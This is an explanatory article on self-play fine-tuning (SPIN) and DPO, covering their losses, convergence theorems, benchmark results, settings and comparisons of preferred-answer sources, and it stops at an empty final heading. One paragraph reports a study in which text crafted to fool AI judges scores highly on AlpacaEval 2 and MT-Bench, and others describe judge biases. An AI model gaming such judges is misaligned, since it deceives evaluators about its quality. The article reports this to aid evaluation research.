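# Self-generated responses as rejected examples in preference optimization

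## Training a model against its own answers

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. In one family of methods, the worse answer is the model's own output, and the better one comes from a person or a stronger teacher model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known of these methods, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), as a way to improve a model without collecting new human data.

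In the SPIN paper's example pair, the question is which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton. The training set's answer opens with a disclaimer about current data, then names buses and adds that the city also has good trains and taxis. The model's own answer was that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. These figures add up to exactly 100, and the model very likely made them up. SPIN uses the training set's answer as the preferred response and the model's as the rejected response, or negative, and trains the model to favor the preferred one. After one round (one cycle of sampling from the model, building pairs and training), the model answered the same question with a disclaimer and a list of buses, trains and ferries, and gave no percentages.

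The procedure preferred the dataset's answer because of its source, and nobody checked whether buses or cars carry more people to work in Southampton. Chen and colleagues describe that source as human, but OpenAI's Turbo models generated the dialogues in their dataset, UltraChat200k, so the preferred answer came from a teacher model.

### The loss and its gradient

A language model gives a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of a whole answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of the answer's tokens in turn. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, called a policy.

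Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use a set of good answers. It minimizes the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over them, which raises their probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) puts many training methods into a common notation, in which SFT gives every token of every target answer a weight of 1. SFT uses no rejected answers, so the invented percentages lose probability only because other answers gain it and probabilities sum to one.

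Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses both halves of the pair. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, normally from just before training. The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for an answer that training has made more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that has become less probable.

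The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the policy to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The setting β, which Chen and colleagues write as λ, scales the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets it move further away. The best policy for this problem gives each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this expression for $r$. They also assumed, as the older method does, that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and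 no separate reward model is needed.

The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does:

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The factor in front of the bracket weights each pair by how wrongly the implicit reward ranks it, from close to zero for a pair in clearly the right order to close to one for a pair in badly the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can cause the model's output to degenerate. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that this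 holds however good or bad the rejected answer is.

At β = 0.1, the value that Tsai and colleagues used, the weight of a pair falls to 0.1 only when the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens long, the probability of each token needs to rise by only about 12% to produce that growth, even if the probability of the rejected answer doesn't change.

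The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, note that this gap can widen while both answers become more probable, or while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Training that "pushes down the negative" may therefore have a different effect in a given run, and measuring both answers' probabilities is the only way to find out.

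### Why use the model's own answers

A response is on-policy if the policy in training produced it, and off-policy if it came from another source, such as a person, a teacher model or an older version of the same model. In the Southampton pair, only the rejected response is on-policy, and only at first. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, distinguish purely on-policy training, which updates the model on new samples immediately and never reuses them, from "batched" training, which collects a dataset of samples and then trains on it for many steps. They concede in a footnote that calling batched training on-policy is an abuse of the term. SPIN uses batched training, so each step of a round moves the policy further from the model that wrote the negatives. Negatives are stale if they came from an earlier version of the model and have not been regenerated since.

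Part of SPIN's appeal is its low price. It needs only the SFT dataset and a machine to sample on, while the DPO-trained model that Chen and colleagues compared it with also used about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4.

Rejected answers sampled from the model being trained are also more relevant to the errors it needs to correct. A ready-made preference dataset contains the mistakes of whichever models its makers sampled. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve. Training on those pairs risks pushing the model toward worse answers while suppressing errors it seldom makes. The model's own samples contain its current errors at roughly the rate it makes them, and the developer can sample again when those errors change.

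Some of the model's own answers are good, so a rule that rejects all of them will sometimes penalize the better answer. The available designs differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

### Three designs

SPIN always labels the given answer as preferred and the model's own as rejected, so it needs no judge. This works as long as the given answers are better and are not too improbable under the model, but either condition may fail. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer who tried human-written refusals of unsafe requests as the preferred answers and the model's own responses as the rejected ones. The refusals had very low probability under the model, and training it to prefer them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. The developer switched to refusals that the model had written under a special instruction.

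A second design pools the given answer with the model's own answers and has a judge determine which are preferred and which are rejected. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its own answer alongside samples from the model being trained, and kept only pairs with a wide gap in rating. This allows the model's answer to be preferred over the teacher's. However, the developer has to pay for the ratings, and the pairs reflect the judge's preferences.

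The remaining option is to have a teacher revise the model's answer and use the revision as the preferred response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct counted two Paris restaurants in a table of five. GPT-4 Turbo's revision corrected the count to three and kept the answer's general outline. Because the two texts share so much, more of the difference between them comes from quality rather than from the habits of two different writers.

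All three designs use text from outside the policy, unlike methods where a judge or reward model only ranks two answers the policy wrote.

### The benchmarks, and how far to trust them

AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench rely on an AI judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. By default, GPT-4 Turbo both supplies the opposing answers and judges which answer is better, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. AI judges favor longer answers, which makes this raw win rate easy to inflate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. The paper corrects for length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting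 the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test. This rate also matches human votes more closely. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, is 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the raw score.

MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 multi-turn questions and scores out of ten. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for examining evaluation results, reports over 80% agreement between GPT-4's verdicts and those of human experts on MT-Bench.

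The other tests have answers that can be right or wrong. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, each with a single number as its answer. IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. *MixEval* (2024) matches questions people ask on the web to similar questions in existing benchmarks, and MixEval-Hard is its difficult subset. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 87.9 on the full set and 64.7 on the hard subset.

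AI judges have weaknesses, some of which affect this kind of training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that judges strongly favored answers in a certain position, usually the first. That problem seems to have faded. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges and found almost no effect of position but a large effect of formatting. Four of the five clearly preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, a bias that length control does not correct. On a sample of 30 such pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%.

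A more worrying problem arises when the teacher and judge are the same or related models, because a student trained on a teacher's answers picks up the teacher's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models to judge the students. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of two judges' rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the relative excess was 24% for one student model and 28% for the other. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero, so the bias depends on which models are paired. The experiments of Tsai and colleagues are highly exposed to this bias because, in their main runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, served as one of the two opponents in the final test and judged that test.

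Automatic benchmarks can also be gamed outright. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every prompt, yet reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench. The text was designed to fool the judge, so this result does not discredit ordinary scores, but a high win rate alone is weak evidence of good answers. A gain that also appears on GSM8K, IFEval or MixEval-Hard deserves more trust, though these tests cover little of what makes an open-ended answer good.

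### What the evidence has to settle

Chen and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, SPIN stops exactly when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. SFT has the same optimum, so if SPIN does better in practice, as they report, the advantage has to come from what the model learns from limited data in a limited number of steps.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO with fixed, high-quality preferred answers and freshly sampled negatives essentially reduces to SFT on the preferred answers, which would mean that the negatives contribute little. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In their experiments, on-policy sampling and explicitly lowering the probability of bad answers each beat methods that only imitate, and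 the two helped most where good answers were rare under the reference model. But a reward model scored their on-policy samples, while SPIN rejects every sample without scoring it, so the result may not apply to SPIN. A clean test would keep the preferred answers the same and change only where the negatives come from.

It is unclear whether on-policy negatives are the source of the gains at all, and researchers also disagree about how good or bad a negative should be. Pan and colleagues saw little change in performance when they varied the quality of the negatives and held the preferred answers fixed, though they accept that DPO cannot learn from a pair whose answers are alike. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want the two answers to be close, so that the pair isolates the improvement. But a nearly perfect negative may be better than the preferred answer, so its label is less reliable than a terrible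 negative's.

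## Running one round of self-play fine-tuning

SPIN labels answers by their source, so a round consists only of sampling and training. It needs a set of prompts with target answers and a model that can already attempt them. Chen and colleagues began with a model that had already gone through SFT on the same dataset. One round has five steps:

1. Take prompts from the SFT dataset, along with their target answers.
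2. Have the current model write one answer to each prompt.
3. Pair each target, as the preferred response, with the model's answer, as the rejected response.
4. Freeze a copy of the current model as the reference model, and train the model on the pairs with a logistic loss.
5. Copy the trained weights. The copy writes the negatives for the next round and serves as its reference model.

Chen and colleagues count rounds from zero, and their "iteration 0" is the first round.

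When training starts, the same model serves as the policy and the reference model, and it also generates the rejected responses. The main theorem about SPIN depends on this match, which a developer can easily break by accident.

Let $\pi_t$ be the model at the start of the round, $y$ the target and $y'$ the model's own answer. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

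Because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

### A worked pair

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through a round, the log-probabilities of the two answers have moved like this:

| Answer | At the start | Now | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (preferred) | −120 | −118 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Model's own (rejected) | −60 | −65 | −5 | −0.5 |

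The margin between the two implicit rewards is 0.7. The loss has fallen from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at the start to $\log(1+e^{-0.7}) \approx 0.40$, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.7) \approx 0.33$.

The model is still far more likely to write its own answer than the target. The difference in log-probability has only shrunk from 60 to 53, which leaves odds of $e^{53}$ to one. The loss doesn't depend on the size of this gap, only on how much each answer's log-probability has changed since the start of the round. That is sensible, since any particular long text is very improbable and training is meant to change how the model generally writes, not to make it reproduce the target.

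Most of the margin in this example comes from the rejected answer. If the target had fallen to −122 and the rejected answer to −69, the margin, loss and weight would be the same, even though the target would have become less probable.

### The game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derived this loss from a game between two players, without starting from anybody's preferences. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that scores answers high when they look like the dataset's and low when they look like the model's. Its simplest goal would be to maximize the average score of the dataset's answers minus that of the model's, but this difference has no upper limit because the player can keep lowering its scores for the model's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore put the difference through the logistic loss, which flattens out once the scores clearly separate the two sources.

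The opponent is a policy $p$ whose answers should get high scores from the main player. It maximizes its average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $p$ and $\pi_t$. This divergence is the average of $\log(p/\pi_t)$ over answers from $p$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best opponent has a closed form:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(f(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

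The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one".

For an arbitrary $f$, there may be no language model with exactly this distribution. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only scoring functions of the form $f(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is a language model. Substituting this $f$ into the main player's objective gives the SPIN loss, and substituting it into the formula for the best opponent gives $\pi_t \cdot \pi/\pi_t$, which is $\pi$.

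The best opponent for the newly trained main player is therefore the newly trained model itself, so the opponent needs no separate training and is updated by copying the main player's weights. A generative adversarial network, the best-known earlier method of this type, instead trains two separate networks, one to produce samples and one to tell them from real data. SPIN uses the same network for both roles, with the main player from one round becoming the opponent in the next.

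The algebra is the same as in DPO, with the main player's score in place of the reward. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods fundamentally different. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on NVIDIA's toolkit for this kind of training, calls the loss functions identical. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes SPIN as repeated DPO with a winner from the SFT data and a loser from the previous policy. These two papers are right about the computation in a single round.

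SPIN differs from DPO mainly in its data and aim. DPO needs two answers to each prompt and a label for which is better. Its derivation treats these labels as noisy, so the better answer sometimes loses. SPIN's labels don't have this noise because they only record where an answer came from. DPO fits a set of preferences in a single run, whereas SPIN is meant to bring the model's distribution closer to the dataset's over several rounds. SPIN also works with other convex, decreasing losses, such as the hinge loss, but it resembles DPO only with the logistic loss.

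The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats SPIN as a way of learning from demonstrations, like SFT, and covers DPO separately. That classification seems better because the dataset's answers alone determine SPIN's target.

### What a fully trained round converges to

Take two possible answers to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. The dataset produces them with probabilities $p(a)$ and $p(b)$, and the model with probabilities $\pi_t(a)$ and $\pi_t(b)$. A pair in which $a$ is preferred to $b$ then turns up with probability $p(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The average logistic loss over these two cases is lowest when the margin between $a$ and $b$ equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. For this to hold for every two answers at once, the implicit reward of each answer $y$ must equal $\log\big(p(y)/\pi_t(y)\big)$ plus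 a constant. Solving for the policy gives Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The theorem assumes that the model can represent this distribution and that training finds the global minimum of the average loss. Real runs fall well short of this because the dataset has one target per prompt, so the model has to learn the rest of the distribution from other prompts, and because training stops after one or two passes through the data.

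In August 2025, Pan and colleagues proved a more general result for DPO, their Theorem 4.3. If the preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. The proof needs no assumption about how preferences arise. SPIN is the special case where $\pi_w$ is the dataset's distribution and $\pi_l$ is the reference model.

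Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy solves a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. In SPIN, this rewards an answer for being more typical of the dataset than of the model. In the Southampton pair, a disclaimer about current data is rewarded if such disclaimers are more common in the dataset than in the model's answers, whether or not the claims that follow are true.

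With β = 1 and negatives from the reference model, $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the two cancel:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \pi_w(y \mid x)$$

The result is exactly the preferred distribution, which ideal SFT also produces. If the negatives come from another model, the cancellation fails. Training then suppresses whatever that model tends to write, and errors that only the reference model makes can remain.

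Developers rarely set β to 1, however. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and a fully trained round overshoots. Suppose the dataset gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model starts out giving each half the time. At β = 1 the model ends up matching the dataset. At β = 0.1 the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to one, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. A second full round would overshoot further in the opposite direction.

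Theorem 5.4 shows why. Each fully trained round multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds for any two answers and the dataset's log-odds for them by $1 - 1/\beta$. This factor is −9 at β = 0.1, zero at β = 1 and 0.8 at β = 5. The difference therefore shrinks from round to round only if β is above one half. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves convergence for β of at least 1, where the KL divergence between the model and the data falls geometrically.

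Chen and colleagues take their theorem as further confirmation that SPIN naturally converges to the dataset's distribution. But with β = 0.1, which they used for most of their rounds, the theorem implies the opposite for fully trained rounds. SPIN probably works at that setting because real rounds stop long before they minimize the loss. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) lists unstable optimization over several rounds as one of SPIN's two major limitations.

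Theorem 5.2 shows that the process can stop only when the model's distribution matches the dataset's. At that point, for any two answers, either one is equally likely to be the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. The model can't gain by favoring one of them, so it does best by staying where it is, with an average loss of $\log 2$. If the distributions differ, then for a small enough β the model can lower the loss by moving to the dataset's distribution. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the process will reach that distribution.

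The proof of Theorem 5.4 also implies that the lowest average loss training can reach is $\log 2$ minus a measure of how easy the two sources are to tell apart. As the model comes to resemble the dataset, this minimum rises toward $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A higher loss in a later round may therefore be a sign of success, although a learning rate that is too low also produces a higher loss.

### The original experiment

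Chen and colleagues published SPIN in January 2024. They tested it on zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned for one epoch, or full pass, over the UltraChat200k dataset. They randomly sampled 50,000 prompts from that dataset, so the model had already trained on the target answers. They kept only the first question and answer from multi-turn dialogues.

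The first round used 50,000 pairs. Each later round used 100,000 pairs, 50,000 with new negatives and the 50,000 from the round before. Every round lasted two epochs.

The main test was the average score on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Besides GSM8K, these were ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

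| Model | Average | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 60.41 | 43.73 | 74.19 | 26.76 | 82.85 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 63.40 | 49.18 | 72.69 | 35.10 | 84.38 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 65.19 | 55.17 | 72.30 | 35.78 | 84.96 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 65.96 | 54.91 | 73.56 | 38.06 | 85.41 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
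| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 65.87 | 54.90 | 73.72 | 38.97 | 85.54 | 59.99 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 rated pairs | 61.31 | 63.65 | 55.19 | 72.61 | 33.43 | 84.44 | 58.52 | – |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 57.76 | 44.39 | 75.77 | 25.85 | 81.69 | 57.89 | – |

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19, so the first round produced more than half of the total gain. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for over three quarters of the total gain, while Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly below where they started. The comparisons between rows still matter, although the absolute scores mean little now.

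The DPO model started from the same SFT checkpoint and was trained on rated pairs from UltraFeedback. SPIN came close to the DPO model's leaderboard average after one round and passed it after two. Running DPO on the same rated pairs after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average again. The paper reports this average as 64.05, although the six scores it lists average 64.74.

SPIN compares less well with DPO on MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues identify the DPO model as Zephyr-7B-Beta, and Shen and colleagues quote a published MT-Bench score of 7.34 for that model, against 6.78 for the best SPIN model. But these scores are not directly comparable, because the published score for Zephyr's SFT stage was 6.64, much higher than the 5.94 that Chen and colleagues measured for their starting model. SPIN gained 0.84 over its starting model, and DPO gained 0.70 over its own.

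Both methods in the comparison learned from OpenAI's models. SPIN used the answers those models wrote for UltraChat as targets, and DPO used GPT-4's ratings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of targets limits how good the trained model can become, and here the limit was the quality of the OpenAI models' answers.

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with further SFT in two ways. One more epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the starting model's average by almost a point. In a separate run, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the full dataset for three epochs, and the second and third epochs added no more than one point. Repeating the same SFT was not a substitute for SPIN, but a better-tuned SFT run might have produced the same gain.

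*SPIN* also tested whether a longer first round could replace the second. Most of the first round's improvement came in its first two epochs, and additional epochs never matched the second round. *SPACE* (2025), which uses a different loss, likewise found on Mistral-7B that generating new answers with the latest model helped much more than additional epochs on the old ones. In SPIN's case, the new negatives may not account for all of the improvement, because the second round also reset the reference model and doubled the number of pairs.

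The paper's sample answers show what the model learned and what it didn't. Asked whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place, the starting model and the model after one round both wrongly answered yes. After two rounds, the model correctly answered no. Another question was how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compared with that in nearby towns. The target answer began by disclaiming access to the latest data and recommended official statistics. After three rounds, the model began with a similar disclaimer but then cited a 2019 PwC report and gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, the kind of precise figure that the target avoids.

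### Settings and software

Shen and colleagues later ran SPIN for a single round, starting from Mistral-7B before any SFT. Their settings differ from the original ones in several ways:

| Setting | Original experiment | Single-round run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral-7B after SFT | Mistral-7B before SFT |
| Rounds | 4 | 1 |
| Epochs per round | 2 | 1 |
| Pairs | 50,000, then 100,000 per round | 50,000 |
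| Pairs per training step | 64 | 64 |
| β | 0.1, then 5.0 in round 4 | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, then 1 × 10⁻⁷ in rounds 3 and 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, falling to 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Optimizer | RMSProp | AdamW |
| Best MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.04 |

Shen and colleagues compare their MT-Bench score of 7.04 with the published 6.64 for Zephyr's SFT stage. Their own SFT run with the same toolkit scored 6.77, which is a fairer baseline and reduces the gain to 0.27. They describe a difference of 0.11 as within the noise, so the gain is probably real but small. DPO after SFT reached 7.60 with the same toolkit. The self-play run also covered about half of the one epoch listed in the table, since 400 training steps of 64 pairs use 25,600 pairs.

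NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*, a practical guide to the toolkit, recommends starting with one round, one epoch and β = 0.1. NVIDIA's developers found that later rounds overfit quickly, and that raising β helped but never enough to make a second round worthwhile. They suggest this may be because their version leaves out the previous round's pairs. Using more than 64 pairs per step gave worse results for a 7-billion-parameter model, but larger models can use 128 or 256. A constant learning rate of 3 or 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked well.

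Chen and colleagues designed SPIN to follow SFT, so the guide is wrong to say that it was designed for models that have had no SFT. The single-round run does show that SPIN can work without SFT.

NVIDIA advises watching three figures during training. The first is accuracy, meaning how often the target's implicit reward exceeds that of the model's own answer. It should rise, but its level doesn't predict scores on MT-Bench or MMLU. The other two are the average implicit rewards of the targets and of the model's own answers, and the gap between them should grow. If the targets' average is negative, the targets have on average become less probable since the round began, even if the gap is wide.

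SPIN takes longer than SFT mainly because it has to sample answers. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, Chen and colleagues needed 1.45 hours to generate 50,000 answers and 4.32 hours to train on them. Later rounds took twice as long to train because they had twice as many pairs. All four rounds took about 36 hours.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) released the official code about five weeks after the paper. Its defaults are β = 0.1 and three epochs, one more epoch than the paper reports. The instructions warn that the datasets of generated answers first uploaded were wrong and that the developers replaced them on April 4, 2024. Hugging Face has also updated the SFT checkpoint since the experiments, so anyone who trains the new checkpoint on the downloaded negatives is using answers that the reference model did not generate. The instructions recommend either loading the old version of the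 checkpoint or generating new answers.

The original experiment kept this match only in the first round. In each later round, half of the negatives came from an earlier model, so Theorem 5.4 describes only the first round exactly. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* treats mixing negatives from two rounds as regularization, a way to limit how far the model moves.

The prompt format can also affect the negatives. Chen and colleagues put each prompt under a plain "Instruction" heading and left a "Response" heading for the model to complete. A model that learned a different chat format during SFT may answer worse in this one, and its negatives would then contain errors that users never see.

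NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining its toolkit in May 2025 and now recommends a successor, NeMo RL, according to a copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, is titled "Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)" but implements a different method from the one described here. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a rule or reward function ranks them. Both the preferred and the rejected response therefore come from the model, and no target answer from a dataset enters the loss. In the example setup, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers GSM8K problems and a rule picks the better answer.

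verl's developers describe this as online DPO, and present it as a way past the ceiling that fixed targets impose. It may well achieve that on math problems, where a program can check the result. But it requires a reliable way to rank answers, which SPIN does without, and its results are not evidence about SPIN. To find out which method a piece of software runs, a developer can check whether the preferred response comes from the dataset or from the model.

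## Choosing the preferred answer

SPIN takes its preferred answers from the SFT dataset. This requires no new answers, but the dataset's quality limits how good the trained model can become. A developer with access to a teacher can instead have the teacher write a fresh answer to each prompt or revise the policy's own answer. A third option is to have a judge rate the teacher's answer alongside several of the policy's and pick the best.

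A fresh answer from the strongest available model looks like the obvious choice. In most of the direct comparisons it did badly.

### Fresh answers against revisions

In August 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 Turbo served as teacher and judge.

| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance |
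|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the policy's answer | Policy's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | Policy's answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two policy answers | The other one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Higher-rated answer in UltraFeedback | Lower-rated answer in UltraFeedback | 18% | 1,203 |

In CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), GPT-4 Turbo revises an answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. Token overlap is the share of all tokens in a pair that appear in both answers, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. CLAIR's pairs are much closer than pairs with fresh answers but only slightly closer than two samples from the same model, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR has the closest pairs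 by a wide margin.

They trained the policy on each dataset with five losses. SFT used only the preferred answers, while DPO used both answers in each pair. APO-zero and APO-down are two versions of their own loss, anchored preference optimization (APO). APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. The fifth loss, KTO-pair, pushes the preferred answer's implicit reward above a moving threshold and the rejected answer's below it. The threshold is the policy's average divergence from the reference model.

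Each run lasted 18 epochs, with β at 0.1 and a saved checkpoint after every epoch. The starting model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard. The table gives the change in points for the best checkpoint, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

| Loss | CLAIR | Stronger Preferred | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.65 (−0.91) | +2.45 (+0.49) | +0.65 (−0.91) | −1.95 (−1.63) |
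| DPO | +0.55 (−1.68) | −5.00 (−6.94) | +4.00 (+0.56) | +1.10 (−0.74) |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 (+0.79) | −1.20 (−5.21) | +2.45 (−0.51) | −1.00 (−2.89) |
| APO-zero | +7.65 (+2.93) | −1.70 (−2.72) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +0.80 (−1.99) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | −6.50 (−12.51) | +3.65 (+1.60) | +2.70 (+0.64) |

The Stronger Preferred column is the most relevant to pairing a teacher's answers with the model's own. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised the score by 2.45 points, so they were good training material. But when the same answers were paired with the policy's own as negatives, even DPO's best checkpoint scored 5 points below the starting model. All four losses that used these pairs made the model worse.

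The published figures contain some errors. The SFT scores for CLAIR and the on-policy judge are identical to two decimal places. The best SFT checkpoint for the off-policy judge scores below the average of all 18 checkpoints, which is impossible. On Stronger Preferred, the APO-zero and APO-down results are nearly swapped between the June version of the test and an August version with different questions, so the paper probably has two rows switched. None of this affects the comparison between DPO and SFT on the fresh answers. On the August version, the best DPO checkpoint lost 3.10 points and the best SFT checkpoint gained 5.05. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO lost 2.89 points of length-controlled win rate and SFT gained 6.99.

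The case for revisions is less secure. The gain of 7.65 points with APO-zero closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same test. On the August version, revisions led the policy's own judged samples by only 5.95 to 5.35. On AlpacaEval 2, the judged samples did better, with a gain of 7.63 against 5.08. The benefit of revisions also depended on the loss, since DPO gained almost nothing from them on the June version. On all three tests, though, DPO did better with revisions than with fresh answers.

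### Why a better answer can make a worse pair

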